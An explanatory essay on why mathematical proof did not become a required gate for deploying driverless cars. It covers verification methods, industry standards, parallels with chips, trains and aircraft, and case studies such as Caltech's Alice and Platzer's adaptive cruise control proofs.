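# Why formal verification did not become the gate for deploying autonomous vehicles

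## What must be shown before a driverless car is allowed on the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within stated conditions. Cars driven by these systems, with nobody at the wheel, now carry paying passengers in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had reached 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state utilities commission data cited by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its largest Chinese counterpart is Apollo Go, the taxi service of the search company Baidu. Apollo Go's cars had covered more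 than 390 million kilometres of automated driving by the end of October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a news report on Baidu's quarterly results. The fleets are still small. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States combined, more than double the number a year earlier.

Driverless cars reached the road without a mathematical proof that they are safe, although some researchers and companies had argued for one. No regulator is publicly known to have required a proof of the whole vehicle before letting it drive. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 instead require audited safety management, tests and a showing of "no unreasonable risk".

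### The parts of the system and the levels of automation

Engineers usually divide the driving task into four parts. Perception uses signals from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to determine where the car is and what surrounds it. Prediction estimates where other road users will be a few seconds from now. Planning computes what the car should do, and control turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

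The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) divides planning into three layers: a mission planner that picks the route, a behavioural planner that makes local choices such as whether to enter an intersection, and a trajectory planner that computes the exact line to follow. Programmers typically build the behavioural planner as a finite state machine, a list of modes with rules for switching between them. A naive version needs fewer than five modes. After programmers patch in the awkward cases found in testing, it may need at least three interacting machines with more than 20 modes each, which makes over 8,000 combinations. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call the result almost impossible to analyse or debug.

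Perception raises a different difficulty. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) point out in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* that most perception software relies heavily on machine learning, so engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, and its output comes with a degree of confidence. Nobody has a compact written definition of "pedestrian" to check that output against.

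Parts that work in isolation can also fail in combination. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car with a trajectory planner, a safety function that brakes hard when the car strays from its path and comes too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller that protects the mechanism by limiting how fast the wheels turn at low speed. Suppose this car makes a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier. It pulls away slowly, cannot steer sharply enough to follow the planned path, and heads for the barrier. The safety function then brakes, which tightens the steering limit further, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. The software design was sound, but an unfortunate choice of parameters caused the failure, and only under particular circumstances. Simulation and testing are poor at catching such faults, which is much of the argument for formal proof.

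The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car can steer and keep its distance, but a human must supervise constantly. Most cars on sale in 2024 were at or below this level. At Level 3, the system drives by itself under certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and a human must take over when asked. At Level 4, the system must handle everything that happens within its conditions, including its own failures, without a human to take over. Robotaxis without a driver are Level 4 vehicles.

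The evidence for a Level 4 taxi has to show more than the evidence for a Level 3 system, because it cannot rely on anyone in the driving seat. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) observe in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that a Level 3 system escapes liability as long as it hands difficult situations to the driver early enough. They add that even if the driver does not respond, a controlled stop with hazard lights on can free the system from liability to some extent.

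### What a proof consists of

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification in every case the model allows. The model describes the states the system can be in and how it moves between them. An environment model adds the proof's assumptions about roads, sensors, weather and other road users. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do.

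A very small example has all of these. A car drives at speed *v* towards a stationary lorry. In the model, the car carries on at the same speed for at most *t* seconds after detecting the lorry, then brakes with a deceleration of at least *b*. The environment model holds that the lorry stays where it is, that the tyres grip well enough for deceleration *b*, and that perception detects the lorry at a distance of at least *D*. The specification requires that the gap never shrink to zero. Elementary mechanics gives the greatest distance the car can travel before it stops:

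*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

So if *D* is greater than *d*, the car never hits the lorry. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with half a second of delay and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, *d* is 10 + 25 = 35 metres, so a car that detects lorries at 40 metres is safe. This result holds for every combination of values that satisfies the condition, including those never tried on the road, so road testing cannot establish it.

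If rain halves the grip, the stopping distance becomes 10 + 50 = 60 metres, and the same car hits the lorry at about 45 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because one of its assumptions has failed. On a dry road, the effect would be similar if the perception system did not detect the lorry until it was 25 metres away.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". They add that, in the past, engineers established the match between the two by hand and ad hoc. Newer synthesis methods reduce the problem by generating a controller directly from the formal model, so the control logic fits the mathematics from the start. Someone still has to measure whether the tyres, the sensors and the other drivers behave as the environment model assumes, and this requires the kinds of evidence that proof might have seemed to replace.

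Researchers on automated vehicles mostly use three methods:

- Theorem proving derives the safety property step by step from axioms and lemmas, often under worst-case assumptions; the lorry calculation is a miniature of it.
- Model checking searches every state that a (usually finite) model can reach, and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, a concrete sequence of events that breaks the specification.
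- Reachability analysis computes the set of all positions and speeds that the vehicles could reach within a given time and checks whether that set touches anything unsafe.

Zhao and colleagues give reachability analysis a special place among them, since it deals naturally with objects in continuous motion.

Writing the specification is difficult. It needs both safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens), because a car that never moves meets most safety properties. Traffic rules can also contradict each other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where one official driving handbook advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked beside such a line, an automated vehicle may have to break one of these rules unless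 the lane is unusually wide. It is then impossible to prove that the vehicle obeys both, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority, and that decision can't be made mathematically.

### Gates, conditions, scenarios and arguments

A deployment gate is a condition that a system must meet before anyone may put it into use. If a carmaker proves a theorem about its braking logic, the proof is evidence, but it is a gate only if permission to drive depends on it.

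Most of the evidence that did count refers to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic for which the maker designed the system. The most visible limit is geographic. When Apollo Go and Uber opened their driverless service in Dubai in August 2026, it covered only the Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim areas at first (Cabral, 2026, *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*). Narrowing the ODD makes every other kind of evidence easier to produce, because that evidence has to cover fewer conditions.

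Scenario-based testing puts a vehicle through a catalogue of traffic situations, in simulation, on a track or on the road. For example, a cyclist might swerve around an open car door, and the testers would vary the speeds, distances and lighting.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal briefing, lists its components as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For example, a company might claim that its car gives way to pedestrians at night, argue this from detection range and braking distance, and support the argument with sensor measurements, scenario results and driving logs. The company can also add a formal proof about the planner, so proof can contribute to a deployment decision without being the gate. Debates about choosing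 between proof and other evidence are often about how much of the argument a proof can support.

### Four questions to put to any evidence

Evidence from road miles, scenario results, proofs and safety cases differs greatly in what it covers, what it assumes, whether it remains valid after a software update, and whether an outsider can check it.

A proof covers every situation within its model, whereas a test catalogue's coverage is measured as a fraction. Zhao and colleagues write the simplest version as *r* = *N*<sub>sv</sub>/*N*<sub>ODD</sub>, where *N*<sub>sv</sub> is the number of different tests in which the car has proved safe and *N*<sub>ODD</sub> is the minimum number that the ODD requires. The numerator is easy to count, but the denominator depends on how wide a range of similar situations one successful test can represent, and Zhao and colleagues call it optimistic to suppose that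 the field has agreed on an answer. Some situations must also be excluded from the count because no driver could survive them, such as when an obstacle appears at too short a distance, and each exclusion needs its own justification. Road miles add little coverage when they repeat the same conditions, as another thousand miles on a quiet highway would.

All of the methods rest on assumptions, but only a proof requires its author to write them down. Simulation works only if the simulator resembles the world closely enough. A mileage record is informative about next year only if next year's roads and traffic are like last year's. These assumptions can be as shaky as the assumption of a dry road in the lorry example, and they are easier to overlook.

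Developers continually change driving software, partly by retraining it on new data, which complicates every method of showing that it is safe. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether every major or minor update requires new tests. They rate proof as the best method for handling updates because, they argue, a small amendment to the proof will often be enough. That is plausible for a change to the planning rules, but much less plausible for a retrained perception network. Retraining may change the detection distance that the proof assumes, and the only way to find out is to measure it again.

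Outsiders can in principle check a proof line by line, or have a computer do so, without learning whether the model fits the car. Burgio and colleagues stress that a vehicle contains components from many companies, some of them competitors, that may not disclose how their products work inside. They propose a kind of contract in which each supplier documents what its component needs from the others and what it delivers in return, and engineers verify that these specifications fit together. The method works without access to a component's internals, but it assumes that every component meets its specification. Burgio and colleagues would therefore add software that monitors the components while the car is running, though they concede that uncertain outputs from learned components make this monitoring difficult too.

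Zhao and colleagues scored formal methods, sampled scenarios and road tests from 0 to 10 on ten criteria. Formal methods did well on scenario coverage and the cost of re-verification, and worst on the realism of their models. Road tests did best on realism and poorly on coverage. Zhao and colleagues are specialists in formal methods who assigned the scores by judgement rather than measurement, and the savings they credit to proof apply only to what has been modelled. Even so, the pattern helps explain why they expect developers to need a combination of methods.

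### Timeline

For laws and approvals up to 2021 the dates follow the overview by Zhao and colleagues, which they describe as incomplete.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2007 | DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, holds its Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars in mock city traffic |
| 2014 | SAE publishes its classification of automation levels |
| June 2017 | Germany legislates for Level 3 vehicles |
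| August 2017 | Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, publishes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, its formal rules for safe driving |
| December 2020 | California approves deployment of vehicles by the delivery company Nuro |
| July 2021 | Germany extends its legislation to Level 4 |
| September 2021 | California approves deployment by Waymo and by Cruise, the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors |
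| November 2021 | Beijing approves robotaxis from Baidu and its competitor Pony.ai, with a safety driver on board |
| December 2021 | Mercedes-Benz obtains approval for a Level 3 lane-keeping system |
| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits after a crash with a pedestrian in San Francisco |
| June 2026 | The UN's vehicle standards forum adopts the first global rules for fully automated driving |

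## Who expected proof to come first, and on what grounds

André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the most direct arguments that a driverless car should need a proof. His research group set out to develop a driving test for robotic cars, and its project page, *Toward a Driver's License Test for Robotic Cars*, explains why that test cannot work like the one people take.

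### The driver's licence argument

Passing a driving test does not show that a learner can handle the next intersection, as Platzer's group acknowledges. Society accepts the test anyway because people adapt quickly to new situations, but a program may not. However hard the test course, some algorithms can pass it and still make systematic mistakes elsewhere. At the extreme, a programmer could store the right steering commands for that one course. An examiner who watches only the car's behaviour cannot tell such a program from a safe one, even if the course has more obstacles. The group notes that telling them apart is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every possible controller.

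The group's remedy is to examine the controller instead of the drive. It describes the software and the car's motion together in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that mix discrete decisions (brake now) with continuous movement. One of its theorems reads:

safelyBehind(*f*, *l*) → [*llc*] safelyBehind(*f*, *l*)

Here *f* is the following car, *l* the car in front, and *llc* the lane controller. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". If the following car starts at a safe distance, it stays at a safe distance whatever the controller does.

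The argument is sound against a fixed test course, but it does not show that proof is necessary. Undecidability also limits proof, since no general method can prove every safe controller safe, and the group proved its theorems for controllers it had developed itself. Testing in situations drawn at random from real traffic is another option. Nobody can write the answers to those situations into the program in advance, and a long enough record without failures puts an upper limit on how often the car fails. The dispute is then about how long that record must be.

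Platzer came close to making proof a condition of adoption in June 2011, after he, Sarah Loos and Ligia Nistor verified a design for cruise control in which cars coordinate with each other. In Carnegie Mellon University's press release *Carnegie Mellon Methods Keep Bugs Out Of Software For Self-Driving Cars* (2011), he said it would be "foolish" to move to such a system "unless we can be certain that it won't create problems of its own". He was talking about cooperating cars on a highway, not taxis in a city. He also cautioned that the theorem covered only straight roads and that any real implementation would be more complicated than the model. According to the project page, some news reports exaggerated the group's results.

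### A start-up, a research programme and a defence agency

nuTonomy, which two robotics researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2013, relied the most openly of any company on formal methods. It tested taxis in Singapore. Its chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, told Ackerman in *nuTonomy to Test World's First Fully Autonomous Taxi Service in Singapore* that its method amounted to "translating specifications on how the car should behave into verifiable software". Engineers gave the car a ranked list of rules. According to IEEE Spectrum's *After Mastering Singapore's Streets*, the first rule was not to hit pedestrians, followed by vehicles and then objects. Maintaining speed and staying on the correct side of the centreline ranked lower, and comfort lower still. The software generated many possible paths and picked the one that best fitted the ranking, so the car could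 cross the centreline to get round a parked vehicle.

Iagnemma used "verifiable" to mean that the logical structures inside the software exactly matched the rules the engineers had written. This guaranteed that the rules were translated correctly, but not that they were sufficient or that the car would detect a pedestrian, since nuTonomy used machine learning to interpret its sensor data. The chief operating officer, Doug Parker, expected accidents to continue (one of the test cars had a minor one that October). He valued formal logic because it let engineers work out afterwards why the car had acted as it did. Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, agreed that formal methods promised provable correctness but told IEEE Spectrum that they were harder to apply where automated cars mix with human drivers. Nobody at nuTonomy proposed keeping cars off the road until a proof was ready,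 and the company was already carrying passengers with a safety driver on board.

The most explicit university programme was "Verified AI". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defined it as the goal of designing AI systems with "strong, ideally provable" assurances of correctness. Most of the paper explains why this is hard, using examples from driving. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible to list all the variables that an environment model needs. A very cautious model, which allows other road users to do almost anything, produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Seshia and his colleagues also ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

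They proposed two ways around these obstacles. Engineers could specify the behaviour of the whole car instead of the perception module, for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. They could also design the car to check, while driving, that the assumptions behind its proof still hold. Five years later the programme had produced useful tools but no proof of a whole vehicle. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia still expected formal methods to play an essential role, but conceded that existing verification techniques did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. Their toolkit mainly searched simulations for cases in which the car failed.

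When the US defence research agency DARPA launched its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017, it argued that showing an automated vehicle to be as safe as a human-operated one by physical trials alone would take millions of trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation gave very little confidence about rare disasters (DARPA, 2017). But the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, gave proof a limited role. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a set of slides for prospective contractors, lists formal verification alongside simulation and system tests as one source of evidence for an assurance case, or safety case. According to the slides, the existing methods apply only to systems that do not learn and that operate in well-characterised environments.

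The programme's illustrative targets were far beyond existing methods, which could handle models with a little over ten dimensions (roughly, ten quantities that vary at once) and no learned components. By the final phase, DARPA hoped to handle 100 dimensions and four to six learned components. It also hoped to cut the number of physical trials to a thousandth of the existing 10,000 to 100,000, which would still leave 10 to 100. In *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy*, HRL Laboratories, one of the contractors, promised tools for verifying mathematically that a vehicle's guidance algorithms are correct and safe. After the first 18 months, DARPA (2020) reported "early signs of progress".

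### Chips, trains and aircraft

These hopes were reasonable, because engineers in other industries had already used proof on important problems. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, because a lookup table on the chip was missing a few entries. Intel offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million. Testing could never have covered every division, since two 64-bit inputs make about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take some 10²² years. Yet the specification fits in a sentence, because an international standard for computer arithmetic defines the right answer for every pair as the exact quotient, rounded by a stated rule. J Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann soon proved the division algorithm of a competing AMD processor correct, and Intel adopted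 formal verification for its own arithmetic units. By the time of their paper, Seshia and colleagues could describe model checking and theorem proving as routine in chip design.

The Paris Métro is a closer parallel because the trains on Line 14 run without drivers. The line opened in 1998, and engineers at Matra Transport wrote its safety-critical software with the B method. An engineer using this method starts with an abstract statement of what the software must guarantee, turns it into code in small steps, and proves at each step that the new version preserves the guarantees of the previous one. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, counted 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 proofs. Only about 8 per cent of the proofs had to be guided by hand.

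The requirements could be written down, for instance that two trains must keep apart and that doors must stay shut while a train is moving. The surroundings could also be controlled, since a metro train runs on its own track in its own tunnel, and on line 14 glass screens separate the platform from the rails. If a proof assumes that nobody walks onto the track, the operator can build a wall to make this true, but a city cannot wall people off from ordinary streets.

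Aviation adopted proof through its certification rules. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, appeared in January 2012 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Formal verification for functional safety*. *Certification for Autonomous Vehicles*, a student paper by Martin, Kim and colleagues at the University of North Carolina, summarises NASA case studies on a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's current and desired state and works out the commands needed to get from one to the other. The system runs on two channels in case one fails. The NASA studies used theorem proving for the requirement that the channels stay synchronised, model checking for the logic that switches between flight modes, and a form of automated code analysis for the control software.

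Proof fitted in easily because DO-178C already requires a chain of documents from high-level requirements to low-level requirements to source code. At each link, the developer must show that the lower level satisfies the higher one. Under the supplement, a proof can replace some of the tests at a link if the formal model is conservative and every lemma is proved. Martin and colleagues also explain that cars would be harder because the sky is emptier than a road, aircraft can rely on radar instead of computer vision, and their operators are professionals.

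None of this made proof the normal route to approval, even in the industries that had used it. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), a review of 25 years' work with the B method, finds that formal methods spread less beyond the railways than one might have expected. The Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying the security of computer products, raised the level at which formal methods become compulsory from 5+ to 6+, on a scale that ends at 7.

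### What the car industry's own standard recommends

Carmakers had a standard for safety-related electronics, ISO 26262, before robotaxis existed. Its first edition appeared in November 2011. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how badly people could be hurt. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that, at each level, the standard marks a method as "highly recommended" or "recommended", or makes no recommendation for or against it.

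In ISO 26262's list of methods for checking a software architecture, as set out by AbsInt, a company that sells software analysis tools, formal verification gets the middle grade, "recommended", at levels C and D. At A and B it has no recommendation either way. Control-flow and data-flow analysis, which trace the order in which a program's steps can run and how values pass between them, are "highly recommended" at C and D. *Formal Methods* (2020), a guide to industrial practice, also reports that the standard does not strictly enforce formal verification. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has stronger wording. According to *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), it lists formal methods as "highly recommended" for systems at high integrity levels. The same review points out that ISO 26262 does require a safety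 case.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) notes that ISO 26262 mentions formal methods only for software architecture and individual software units. The standard does not recommend them for feedback systems, in which the sensors, controller and moving vehicle act on each other. Platzer's theorems describe systems of this kind.

Within that scope, some suppliers do use proof. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes a process in which programmers write a unit's requirements as contracts in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. A tool then proves that the code fulfils the contracts and cannot crash from errors such as division by zero. The process does not cover requirements for the embedded software as a whole.

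### The quarrel over program proof

Long before anyone tried to verify a car, computer scientists and philosophers disagreed about what a proof of a program could establish. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proof in mathematics is a social process, in which belief in a theorem grows as colleagues read it, discuss it, look for holes and use it in their own work. They said program verifications never go through this process because they are long and tedious and nobody wants to read them. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) presents this argument alongside the reply of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted to replace trust between people with formal steps that anyone can check.

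Proof assistants have since weakened the objection considerably. These programs check every step of a proof. In many of them a small core does the checking, so people need to trust only that core, not thousands of pages of proof. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of two papers on provably safe AI, goes further and blames the attitude of the 1979 article for 45 years of "disastrous consequences".

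Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that no proof connects the model behind a specification to the world, an objection that still holds however much checking improves. Smith recalled that in October 1960 the American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack after picking up the rising moon, which nobody had thought to include in the model. Even a flawless proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

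In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer drew a sharper distinction between an algorithm, which is an abstract object that one can prove things about as in geometry, and a running program, which is a physical process that we learn about by observation. Several prominent computer scientists protested furiously, partly because they had never claimed absolute certainty about machines. Their better reply was that a proof is conditional on physical facts that engineers can measure. Fetzer's point still holds, and it matters more for a car than for a chip. A chipmaker can test whether a transistor behaves as the model assumes, but for a car on a city street at night, most of the work is in checking the model.

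In the 1980s, engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor to be simple enough to prove correct, and its promoters advertised it as formally proven. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University had proved only part of the connection between the top-level specification and the more detailed descriptions of the chip. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to the design, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claim in 1991 but went into liquidation before a judge could rule on what counts as a proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who with two colleagues had predicted such litigation in 1987, recounts the case in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). A regulator who demanded a proof for a car would also have to specify which description of the vehicle it must cover, and in how much detail.

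MacKenzie also took up a question that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had asked about how software got so reliable without proof. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, both men credited better programming languages, inspection, testing and defensive programming. MacKenzie wondered how long that reliability would last as systems grew more complex. Gleirscher and colleagues favour formal methods, but admit that there is still little strong evidence that these methods are effective in practice and that most of the evidence is anecdotal. Advocates of a proof requirement for cars therefore had a good argument about the limits of testing, but little data showing that proof led to safer products.

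### How widely people expected a gate

Hardly anyone on the public record argued that no automated car should drive until someone had proved it safe. Platzer's licence argument implies something like this, and his 2011 remark comes close to it for one kind of highway system. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote only that it is "desirable", "when possible", for systems such as self-driving cars to be verifiable. Edelstein (2017), in *Intel Wants to Use Math to Prove Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, reported that Mobileye and its new owner, Intel, proposed a mathematical definition of safe driving to the industry in October 2017. That definition covered the car's driving decisions, not the whole vehicle. A research community expected proof to become important, and a few people in it thought proof should come first.

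Some researchers still hold this hope. One quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Toward safer self driving cars* says his team has proved its software formally correct and now needs to demonstrate it in practice, starting in a simulator. One reason current cars do not fully rely on such methods, he says, is the amount of computation required.

There is no sign that regulators expected proof to come first. DARPA is a government body, but it funds research and does not license cars. The federal policy that the United States issued in 2016 asked manufacturers for a safety assessment, not a formal proof. Singapore would have been the most likely exception, because it had a unified government and a local fleet whose makers advertised verifiable software. Its officials had looked to Europe and the United States for rules to copy and found none. "No one really knows how to test and certify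 them," Tan Kong Hwee of the Singapore Economic Development Board told IEEE Spectrum, and the government began working out the rules with universities and the companies.

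## What was proved about vehicles, and under which assumptions

Alice, a converted Ford van, was the California Institute of Technology's driverless entry in the 2007 Urban Challenge. It stuttered beside a concrete barrier, and that failure prompted a proof about its software.

### Alice at the intersection

*Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010) describes Alice, an autonomous van that ran about 25 programs at once on 25 processors. In one test of the qualifying event, Alice had to pull out from a standstill, turn left into a loop of 10 to 12 cars with human drivers, and keep circling for half an hour. On both attempts it got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, behaved unsafely and came close to a collision. Each time the van ran wide of the planned turn, the safety braking slowed it, which tightened the steering limit and made it run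 wide again. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of field testing before the event did not reveal this cycle.

In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues later built a mathematical model of the van and its controller. At fixed intervals the controller measures the van's distance from the path, *e*<sub>1</sub>, and the angle between its heading and the path, *e*<sub>2</sub>. It then commands a steering angle of −*k*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>, where the constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> set how strongly it corrects each error. The steering angle may not exceed *δv*, where *v* is the speed and *δ* is a constant, so a van at walking pace can hardly turn. They proved that the van in this model always stays within a fixed distance of the path and reaches its waypoints one after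 another.

The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. Here the van is in the set when it is close to the path, roughly aligned with it, and moving fast enough that the steering limit does not interfere. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues showed that a van in this set is still in it when the controller next runs. They also showed that the van's errors shrink as it drives along a straight segment, so it can safely take a sharper turn after a long segment than after a short one.

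This produced two conditions that an engineer can check. Each segment of the planned path must have a minimum length, and that length limits how sharp the next turn may be. The brakes may come on only above a certain speed and must release before the van becomes too slow to steer. Settings that permit sharper turns also require the brakes to stay off until higher speeds. The team had never calculated this trade-off and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. In simulation, the van managed a sharp left turn when the path met the first condition and stuttered when the path did not.

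Simulation had not produced such a rule, and a planner that followed it would have avoided the fault. But the analysis came after the failure, when its authors already knew which parts of the software to model. They left out obstacles and other traffic, so the theorem guarantees that a moving van follows its path but not that the path is clear. They also assumed that the planner supplies paths that meet the condition. The invariant requires a minimum speed, so the theorem does not cover the standing start of Alice's test or stopping for a pedestrian.

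### From two cars to a whole highway

Four years after the Urban Challenge, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, did prove the absence of collisions, for any number of cars on any number of lanes. They began with two cars in one lane. The follower is safely behind the leader if

*x*<sub>f</sub> + *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*) < *x*<sub>l</sub> + *v*<sub>l</sub>²/(2*B*)

where *x* is position and *v* is speed, with f for the follower and l for the leader. *B* is the hardest that any car can brake, and *b* is the braking that every car can be sure of achieving. The left side is the point where the follower would stop and the right side the point where the leader would stop. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with *b* at 6 and *B* at 9 metres per second squared. The follower then needs 75 metres to stop and the leader may need only 50, so the gap must exceed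 25 metres.

That would be enough if both drivers braked at the same instant. In the model, the follower may take up to *ε* seconds to learn what the leader is doing, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at its maximum rate *A*. The extra distance is

(*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*<sub>f</sub>)

With half a second of delay and *A* at 2 metres per second squared, this comes to about 20 metres. The follower may therefore choose its acceleration freely only if the gap exceeds about 45 metres, and must brake otherwise. These formulas make the lane-controller theorem from Platzer's driving-licence project precise. Loos and colleagues proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with physical motion.

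They then extended the result to a long line of cars, where small reaction delays can add up until a car near the back has no room left. The proof rules this out because each car keeps enough distance to stop safely, whatever the cars ahead do. Next, they allowed cars to enter and leave the lane, as long as each newcomer has a safe gap in front and behind. Finally, they joined many lanes into a highway, where a car changing lanes counts as being in both until it finishes. These extensions do not depend on the details of acceleration and braking, so an engineer with a different cruise controller would only have to redo the proof for two cars.

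The proof covered an unlimited number of cars, which no test programme could do. It also allowed sensor updates to arrive at irregular intervals, whereas the analysis of Alice had assumed regular ones. Loos and colleagues assumed that lanes are straight, that every car gets accurate information about the car ahead within *ε* seconds, and that a command to brake takes effect at once. They left sensor inaccuracy and clock synchronisation for future work.

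The hardest assumption to meet on a public road is that every car follows the control rule. The theorem does not cover a human driver who cuts in ten metres ahead, and the model includes no pedestrians. Platzer mainly claimed that verification was feasible. He said in Carnegie Mellon University's press release that researchers now knew "these future systems aren't so complex that we can't verify their safety".

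### Proving the next few seconds

Loos and her colleagues wrote their proof once, in advance, for every situation in the model. In online verification, the car's computer proves only that the next few seconds are safe, and repeats the proof many times during a journey. Its main technique is reachability analysis, which Matthias Althoff and co-workers had earlier applied to one scenario. Loos and her colleagues describe that scenario as a wrong-way driver threatening two automated cars on a three-lane road.

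In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and John Dolan ran the calculation aboard a moving automated car at Carnegie Mellon. For each planned manoeuvre, the computer calculates the region the car could reach, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances, and the region other road users could reach, given limits on how they can accelerate and where they may drive. If the two regions never overlap, the manoeuvre is safe for every behaviour the model allows.

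A plan that is safe for the next three seconds can still lead to a situation with no way out. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020), by Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Althoff, addresses this with a car that always keeps a verified fallback manoeuvre in reserve, typically one that ends at a standstill in a safe place. While the car drives the first part of its current plan, its computer checks the next plan together with a new fallback. The car adopts them only if both pass in time; otherwise it carries out the old fallback. In tests on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that did not account for other road users.

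The method guarantees that the car will not cause an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. This assumption is hard to avoid, because if the model allowed pedestrians and drivers to do anything physically possible, the regions they might occupy would soon fill the street and no plan would pass. The method also needs a correct list of what is around the car, or at least a cautious allowance for what its sensors cannot see, because a cyclist the car fails to detect is not included in the calculation.

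A runtime monitor uses the same division of labour. It is a simple checker that watches a complex system and overrides it when a safety rule is about to be broken. For example, it might apply the distance rule for two cars and brake whenever the gap becomes too small. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and its braking response, however complicated the planner is. But the monitor usually depends on the same perception software as the planner. Burgio and colleagues give the example of a component that predicts, with a stated level of confidence, that the driver will fall asleep in five minutes. An ordinary monitor can only process statements that are true or false, so it cannot handle this prediction without a theory of how much confidence is enough.

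### Case studies from inside the industry

Selvaraj, then working at the Swedish driving-software company Zenuity, noted in *On Provably Correct Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (2020) that carmakers had had some success with formal verification but rarely used it as a standard tool. His doctoral thesis, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (2022), reports the results of applying several formal methods to existing driving software.

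One module managed the stages of an automated lane change and had to meet a simple requirement, that the car always moves to the side it is indicating. Selvaraj translated the code by hand into two kinds of finite-state model and ran a search tool on each. Both tools found a sequence of events that broke the requirement. Reviews and simulation then confirmed that the bug was in the program itself.

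Selvaraj also tried to prove the code correct directly, by rewriting it in SPARK and breaking the requirement down into detailed contracts for individual subprograms. The tool could not prove some of them, and its feedback often did not make clear whether the code or the contract was wrong. The search tools had avoided this difficulty only because somebody had first translated the program by hand, which takes time and can introduce errors. He also experimented with two algorithms that learn a model by querying the program. Only one produced a model, and he did not verify it.

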